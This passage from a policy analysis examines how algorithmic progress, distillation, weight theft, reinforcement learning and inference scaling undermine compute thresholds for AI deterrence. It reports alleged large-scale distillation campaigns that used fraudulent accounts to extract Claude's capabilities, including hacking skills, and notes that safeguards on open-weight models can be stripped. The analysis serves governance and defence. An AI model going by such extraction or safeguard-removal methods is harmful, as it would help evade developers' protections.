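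If the gains depend on scale, a compute limit might stay effective for longer than the historical rate of progress suggests. Some improvements help only modestly in small runs but much more in large ones, so developers under a cap might never discover them. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restrictions on scaling could slow algorithmic progress substantially. But a limit wouldn't undo the gains that developers already have. Even MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale at which the transformer's advantage appears.

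Much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of training data for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using the newest recipe and data together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year. They think larger runs would show a bigger gain, partly because some improvements only matter at scale. They also point out that most of the data collections were better selections from the same scrape of the web, which developers can't keep refining forever. A rival could therefore get well ahead by filtering text, without inventing anything that would look like a breakthrough to an intelligence service.

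### Much higher estimates from recent models

Studies of newer models have found far larger yearly reductions in the compute needed. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it fell. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess, which takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

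Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart, show how such a rate would affect a compute limit. The later one did better on tests and took roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a tenth as much as the earlier one. That would have put it just under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the earlier model would have broken. However, it also wrote much longer answers, and the extra compute needed to produce them offset some of the saving in training.

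Other direct comparisons are just as erratic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual gains ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and called the method unreliable. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar scores and around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies an annual gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. A more plausible explanation is that the two companies were never equally efficient.

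Scher also measured *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly developers can repeat an existing capability with less compute, whereas Ho and colleagues measured *frontier* progress, which is how much better algorithms help developers reach a new capability. Catch-up is often faster because later developers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the first model, including by training on its output. Newer models may also be better prepared for the tests used, which would exaggerate both rates.

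A government relying on deterrence should care most about frontier progress until somebody builds the AI it is trying to prevent. After that, the catch-up rate determines how soon others could build it while staying below the trigger.

Two recent reviews of the evidence disagree about how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho admits that this looks odd, because it would make DeepSeek's V3 model about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, and the two designs aren't that different. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight in that average to the efficiency of running models, because the paper is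 about how many automated researchers a fixed set of chips could support.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | FLOP needed in two years for what takes 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Tadepalli | Training and running models, pooled | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
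| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 | 10²⁵ |
| Scher, measured | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.8 × 10²³ |

The top and bottom of the last column differ by a factor of more than a thousand after only two years. Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as a limit allows. The time until a developer could train it without breaking the limit is:

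years = log(10) ÷ log(g)

That gives about five years at Patel and Han's rate, a little over two years at Ho and colleagues' rate, and less than seven months at the 60-fold rate. Whether governments could keep up by lowering the limit depends heavily on which rate is right.

### Falling prices are a different measure

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures what customers pay to run a model, not how many operations a developer needs to train one, so it can't be used as g.

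Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When it compared only models that anyone can download, to reduce the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. Even this smaller figure measures gains in running models rather than training them.

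A falling price for a model's answers can mean that the developer used more training compute. Developers often train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A rival that judged training runs by the price of answers could therefore mistake a larger run for a smaller one.

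### More builders and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. In the paper's model, cheaper hardware gives developers more operations for the same money, and better algorithms give them more performance from the same number of operations. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys better performance, so developers who were already ahead also advance.

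Because of the access effect, a trigger misses some training runs. If g were 3, a model that now takes 100,000 H100s 29 days to train at 40% utilisation would take about 11,000 of them the same time in two years, and about 3,700 in three. A site with 3,700 H100s would be well below the 10 MW detection floor. If g were 10, about 1,000 chips would be enough after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power, or start by monitoring a large share.

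The performance effect raises the danger at sites the rival already knows about. If g is 3, then two years from now the same 100,000 chips could train a model that would need 900,000 today. Satellite images would show no change in the building or its chillers. A threat tied to the number of chips or their electricity use would not apply, because neither would have changed.

However, the performance effect is also one of the better arguments for compute triggers. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most compute to reach dangerous capabilities first, because large developers benefit from the same improvements as small ones. A government worried about the first dangerous AI can therefore concentrate on the largest clusters before turning to smaller ones. The argument is weaker where performance has a ceiling, since followers catch up once the leaders can't get much better.

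Training compute also becomes a weaker measure of AI capability if the trigger works. When two states keep their training runs under the same limit, neither can lead by using more hardware, so the one with better methods will have the better AI. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies may keep their algorithmic advances to themselves. A limit on compute could thus shift the competition from hardware, which a rival can see, to algorithms that are mostly hidden from it.

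### Sudden jumps

Algorithmic progress comes in uneven steps, which annual averages don't show. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls an improvement that saves compute a "compute multiplier". He writes that every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2-fold, sometimes finds one of about twofold and very occasionally finds one of about tenfold.

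A discovery that cut the computing needed tenfold would eliminate a government's safety margin at once if the government believed that dangerous AI took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and had set its trigger at 10²⁶. Steady progress of threefold a year would give it about two years to revise the trigger. After a tenfold discovery, a rival could start a dangerous run the following week, on chips it already had, without exceeding the trigger. A lower trigger would still leave a margin after one such discovery, but it would also apply to many more commercial projects.

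Gundlach and colleagues think some new methods show their value only in large training runs. A developer would have to test such a method on a big cluster to be sure of the gain. This helps a rival state a little, because it might notice the cluster, though not what the developer was testing on it.

Automated research could make progress faster and less predictable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that finding better algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. Tadepalli simulated whether AI progress could then keep accelerating without extra chips or human researchers, and it did in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain, and the rate of efficiency gains is the most important unknown. If progress did accelerate, a limit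 based on past rates would be out of date just as fully automated AI research began.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models on some tasks, apparently for much less money. DeepSeek made R1 by giving additional training in reasoning to V3, a model it had released a month earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that V3 used a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3, the next best model that anyone could download. It attributes the saving to a more compact way of storing information about earlier text, improvements to mixture-of-experts, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

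Arnold, in AI Frontiers, cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a rival's chips and data centres are unreliable guides to its progress. The article quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which inferred from officials' surprise that American intelligence agencies had given no proper warning of what DeepSeek had done.

Amodei replied to the general alarm within about a week of the release, arguing that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei estimated that training costs for a given quality were falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 came close to matching American models seven to ten months older. That trend alone would make V3 three to four times cheaper to train than those models. V3 was also about half as good on the scale Amodei used, which raised the expected saving to about eightfold. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since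 he headed a competitor and advocated export controls on chips to China, but the arithmetic is consistent with most estimates of g.

How unusual V3's efficiency looks depends on which model it is compared with. Llama 3's largest version came out only five months before V3, so a tenfold reduction relative to it equals about 250-fold a year. Compared with the more efficient American models that Amodei had in mind, V3 looks ordinary. People who judged DeepSeek against Llama, or against the billions of dollars that American companies were spending in total, had good reason to be astonished.

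Anyone who had counted DeepSeek's chips should have been less surprised. Amodei cites reports that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, worth around $1 billion. Some were slower versions made for China, but if they had all been as fast as H100s, they could have performed R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half days at 40% utilisation. A threshold of 10,000 or even 40,000 chips held by a country or company would have drawn attention to DeepSeek.

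R1 would have fallen below most thresholds on training compute. It used less than half the compute set by the European Union's threshold, and only the proposed limits of 10²⁴ FLOP are low enough to have covered it. This suggests that Arnold's warning applies more to limits in FLOP than to counts of chips.

Amodei's trend and Arnold's complaint are compatible. A government with a good estimate of g could have expected some company to train a model like V3 around the end of 2024, but it could not have used the estimate to predict which one. Amodei thought the significant novelty was that a Chinese company got there first. Outsiders could work out the compute because DeepSeek released its models and published papers on how it had trained them. A state building AI for strategic advantage would have strong reasons to keep both its models and its training methods secret.

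## Distillation, open weights and theft: capability without a large training run

A developer can also use less computing by relying on a model that someone else has trained. It can train its own model on that model's answers, download that model if the owner allows it, or steal it. The large training run has already happened, usually at another company and often in another country, so a limit on the developer's own computing doesn't cover it.

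### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of a stronger one, the *teacher*. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces it to a 2015 paper on image recognition by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible label. If the teacher rated a photograph 80% dog and 15% wolf, the student also learned something about what wolves look like.

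With language models, a developer usually sends the teacher a long list of questions and trains the student to reproduce the replies. The most valuable replies include a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, so many American companies hide the full traces. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a teacher can also remove errors from the student's training data or grade the student's attempts at hard problems.

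Developers do this to their own models all the time. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out. (Helen Toner leads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.)

### Whose operations count

Two rules of thumb give the compute needed for distillation. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2.

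Suppose two governments agree on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American company has already trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A foreign developer pretrains a student model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek's R1 took, and then trains it on 400 billion tokens of the American model's replies. The American model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and the student uses 100 billion.

| Step | FLOP | Whose chips |
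|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁶ | The American company's |
| Generating the replies | 4 × 10²³ | The American company's |
| Pretraining the student | 4 × 10²⁴ | The foreign developer's |
| Training the student on the replies | 2.4 × 10²³ | The foreign developer's |

The foreign developer has performed 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could do all of it in 12 days. Training on the teacher's replies would take 17 hours of that. If the teacher's own training also counts, the total is three times the limit.

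There is a good case for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The compute limit is a stand-in for capability, and some of the student's capability came from the teacher's training run. If the teacher's compute doesn't count, a company could train one very large model before the limit takes effect and keep making strong smaller ones from it for years.

But if the teacher's whole total counts toward every student's, a university that trains a tiny model on a thousand of the replies has also broken the limit. So has almost anyone who trains on recent web pages, which contain plenty of AI-generated text. It would be fairer to count only a share of the teacher's total, based on how much of its output the student used, but a few well-chosen replies can improve a student more than millions of ordinary ones. Aguirre's proposed cap includes the compute used to prepare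 training data. That would presumably cover the 4 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate the replies, which hardly changes the total. A separate rule against large-scale training on the output of a model above the limit would probably work better than any adjustment to the count.

Either kind of rule is hard to check. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent way to tell whether developers had used distillation to get round a compute threshold. The teacher model's owner is best placed to detect distillation, because the questions pass through its computers. When a company distils its own model, or downloads a teacher and runs it privately, nobody outside the company sees the questions. Washington might therefore learn that a Chinese company was distilling an American model, while Beijing would have no comparable way to learn that Google was distilling Gemini.

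### What passes to the student

Distillation can transfer some skills from one model to another with very little compute. In January 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers collected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. The resulting model, s1, scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics contest, up from 27% before the training, and 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Gemini model scored 60%, which is one more correct answer on a contest of 30 problems.

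But the Qwen model was already strong. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain it, so s1 is better evidence that distillation can add a skill with little additional compute than that it can replace a large training run.

DeepSeek tried the same thing with more data, training a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. The student scored 73% on the contest, against 80% for R1, but trailed R1 by more than nine points on graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model scored only 47% on the contest.

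Student models much smaller than their teachers learn less from distillation. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three commercial teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training on the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score on grade-school mathematics problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. The reasoning helped much less on a harder set of competition problems, where the score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16% with it and to 11% with final answers alone.

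Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a leading model. CNAS explains that it would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than on abstract puzzles, which could result from heavy distillation or from a decision to focus on skills that customers will pay for.

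### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges totalled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

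The numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to extract Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

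Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

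The US government made its own accusations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named six developers, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Some of their dates conflict with release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 by the middle of 2025, but both models came out after that, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January.

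ABC News reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and that four of the named companies did not immediately respond to questions. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but the American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

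American experts don't agree on how much distillation has helped China. On 16 April, the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on the subject and released *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which lists "industrial-scale fraud" against American developers alongside chip purchases and smuggling. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified at the hearing that distillation should be stopped but can improve a model only so much. He cited Chinese laboratories' published research as evidence that they also innovate. Six days later, Toner told a Senate committee that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. In July, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models.

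The public evidence better supports Chan and Toner's position. The exchange counts show that Chinese companies wanted the data badly, but not how much it improved their models. The agencies may have secret evidence for their stronger claim.

A company can respond to distillation without attacking anything abroad. Anthropic bans accounts and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, and the three agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. Such defenses are partly effective. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards were too strong. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's best model.

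### Downloaded and stolen weights

Distillation only approximates a model, but someone who has the model's *weights*, its parameters stored in a file, has the model itself. According to Toner, the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Copying a four-terabyte file at one gigabit per second takes about nine hours.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Chan describes this as the strategy of many Chinese companies, and developers from Japan to Silicon Valley now use their models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that any government or group can use an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, though it also says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private.

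Publication and theft of model weights look the same to a state watching for large training runs, because the recipient does no training. A rival that had threatened to disrupt any run above 10²⁶ FLOP would find that the run had finished months earlier in a different country, perhaps the rival's own. Destroying the recipient's data centre wouldn't destroy the other copies. A limit on training wouldn't constrain the recipient, but a limit on clusters still would to some extent, because the recipient needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run thousands of copies.

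Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading model's weights, but thieves have taken other information. Toner mentions three cases. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing secrets about AI chips. In April, Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers, suffered a breach. An important algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, so a spy can memorize it. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

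A compute trigger could make theft more attractive. If a state expects to be attacked for training a large model but not for secretly copying one, it has a strong reason to spend money on espionage. MAIM adds to the problem because the hackers and insiders who could sabotage a rival's training run could often copy the model as well.

### Followers and the first run

Distillation and theft both require that someone else has already trained a strong model. If deterrence stopped the first dangerous training run, there would be no such model to distill or steal. A compute trigger aimed at the leading developer can therefore be useful even if it misses everyone who comes after.

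How well this holds up depends on whether student models can overtake their teachers. The closest known case among leading models is Kimi K3, which the three agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, puts Kimi K3 slightly behind Fable 5, at 158 to 163, on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests. SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate the effect of distillation from Chinese companies' own progress.

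Distilling another developer's models does not rule out overtaking it, contrary to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites a 2018 result in which a student model could outperform a teacher of the same design on new examples, so the teacher's performance is not a fixed limit, at least for small models. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. When the teacher only grades the student's answers, the student may find solutions that the teacher could recognise but not produce. A developer that has caught up by distillation can then do its own research. Anthropic says that Alibaba was already using Claude to help with research on model design.

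Anthropic argues that distillers still need a minimum amount of computing, so limits on chips would constrain them somewhat. That is probably true, but the minimum may be low. In the worked example, nearly all of the student's operations went into ordinary pretraining, which a developer could skip by starting from a downloaded model.

Secrecy protects a leader better than selling access does. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. If a government project sold no access, rivals could copy it only by theft. A leader that does sell access may not keep its advantage for long. Citing Epoch AI, Mahmood (2026) told the April House hearing in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If a state let its own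 companies build and sell a dangerous model while threatening any rival that trained one, the rival might have something similar about seven months later without crossing the line.

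## Reinforcement learning and inference outside pretraining limits

Besides distilling someone else's model, a developer can greatly improve its own after pretraining through reinforcement learning, and then improve the finished model's performance further by letting it compute for longer on each question. A limit that counts only pretraining operations covers neither the reinforcement learning nor the extra computation per question.

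### Attempts, scores and updates

Reinforcement learning means rewarding a model for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Developers now rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The training runs in a loop:

1. The model writes several attempts, say 16, at each problem in a batch.
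2. A program scores every attempt, for instance by comparing the answer with the correct one or by running the code.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the better ones.
4. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy, and it needs no stronger teacher.

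### Where the computing goes

The rules of thumb from the distillation example also give the cost of each part of the loop:

generating T tokens ≈ 2 × N × T

training on T tokens ≈ 6 × N × T

If a model uses N parameters for each token, producing a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, because working out how each parameter should change adds about 4N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses these figures to compare the compute used in reinforcement learning with that used in ordinary training.

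If every attempt goes into an update, generation accounts for only two of every eight operations. But developers may discard many attempts, which raises generation's share. When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Generation also leaves chips idle much of the time, because they must reread the model's parameters from memory for each token. Nvidia's B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, or 4 trillion 16-bit parameters. At two operations per parameter, a chip working on one answer at a time would perform 8 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its FP16 speed. Working on 100 answers at once could raise that to around 30%, but the stored data for each answer also takes up memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for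 pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though its appendix gives a lower range of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

The next table assumes 40% utilisation for updates and 10% for generation.

| Share of generated tokens used in updates | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| A third | 50% | 80% |
| A tenth | 77% | 93% |

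*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed compute budget. When simple rules did the scoring, the best division often gave about 72% of operations to updates. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, that share fell to about 45% when a second model did the scoring and its operations counted toward the budget. Generation therefore does not always use more FLOP than updates, though it can still take up most of the chips' time.

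This matters for detection because the groups of chips that generate attempts need to exchange little data with one another. Each group holds a copy of the model, receives new weights from time to time and sends back text. At 25 Gbit/s, the bandwidth limit in MIRI's draft treaty, sending a trillion tokens at three bytes each would take about 16 minutes, and sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 11 minutes. A developer could therefore spread the generation over many sites and run only the weight updates on a tightly connected cluster. In the three cases in the table, that cluster would need between 7% and 43% of the chips.

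Reinforcement learning also weakens Scher and Thiergart's idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips to what they need for sending text to users. Groups limited this way could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on, because those attempts are text.

Software that monitors a data centre from inside might do better. Ansari reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but this was in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated. Researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning already look much like answers to customers, so they would need hardly any disguise.

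### The share of frontier training

Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute, so the evidence is limited. The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a large share comes from Grok 4, released in July 2025. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) relays a report that xAI used about as much compute for the model's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. If so, a limit on pretraining would have covered only about half of the model's training compute. If the report compared chip time rather than operations, reinforcement learning's share of FLOP would be lower.

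The share appears smaller but still substantial for DeepSeek's models. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ in total. The difference is about a quarter of R1's total, but both figures are rounded, so the true share could be well above or below that.

Compute used for reinforcement learning trended upwards in 2025. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the industry for SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning and that the laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing it. A developer that starts with a small amount can increase it quickly, because if reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only roughly doubles the total.

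How far reinforcement learning's share of training compute will rise is less clear. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest part. Neither result is a good guide to the biggest training runs, but they suggest that a strong pretrained model remains necessary, so a pretraining limit would still constrain developers somewhat.

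### What the rules count

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play, so the ban covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining alone would miss.

The draft treaty also sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on *post-training*, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so the treaty could not keep people from using them, but it could prevent large modifications. The cap is fairly strict. On the rounded figures, the post-training that turned V3 into R1 would have exceeded it about tenfold. The student model in the distillation example would also have exceeded it,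 using 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to learn from the American model's replies.

The lower limit also reduces the warning time. The 16 H100-equivalents allowed outside monitored facilities would reach it in 73 days at peak FP16 speed, compared with two years for the main limit.

Scher and colleagues leave open whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the post-training limit. A developer that uses 6 × 10²² FLOP to generate attempts and another 6 × 10²² to update the model is within the limit if only the updates count, and 20% over it if both count. Two governments would have to settle this before either could accuse the other of a violation.

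Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

| Computing | Counts towards the EU total? | Counts towards MIRI's limits? |
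|---|---|---|
| Updates in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Privately generated data, including discarded samples | Yes | Unclear |
| Generated data that anyone can access | No | Unclear |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | No | Only as a run of its own |
| Failed experiments that taught the staff something | No | Only as runs of their own |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No | Only as a run of its own |
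| Running the finished model for customers | No | No |

The Commission exempts public synthetic data (third row) because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This leaves a loophole, because a developer near the threshold could publish the data it had generated and then leave the compute used to generate it out of its total.

The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator can resolve a doubtful case by asking for more documents, but 30% is a wide margin for a rule that could lead to sabotage.

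### Experiments and modified models

Excluding failed experiments makes sense for classifying a single model, but it omits most of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

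These are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time, so final runs probably took a larger share of the operations than of the spending. But a foreign analyst who knew OpenAI's research budget and assumed that it all went into one model would still have overestimated that model's cost at least tenfold. Developers also use experiments to find more efficient methods, and a limit on single runs allows any number of experiments as long as each is small enough.

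According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model is in the EU's highest-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Modifications on this scale are plausible. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how the software company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, continued its pretraining with an emphasis on code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Whether Cursor would count as the provider in Europe depends on how much compute it used relative to what Moonshot used for Kimi.

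A relative limit allows larger modifications to larger models. For R1, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times MIRI's post-training limit. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute if the model is bigger. That is a sensible way to decide who should document a change, but it doesn't limit danger well, because the most capable models could get the most additional training.

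### More computing per question

A developer can improve a model's answers without changing its weights by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. This is called *inference scaling*. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much computing.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model with about 4 billion parameters. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per attempt. On a hard high-school mathematics contest, the copy scored 41.3 percentage points higher than the original when each had 8,000 tokens per answer, but 22.3 points lower when each had 64,000.

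The copy had learned to stop early, while the original kept improving as its token limit rose. Unless the copy did worse with more tokens, the original must have gained at least about 64 points from the longer limit alone. Part of that gain probably came from finishing answers that the shorter limit had cut off. Writing 64,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is tiny compared with any compute limit and takes an H100 half a second at peak speed.

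Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord also cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute.

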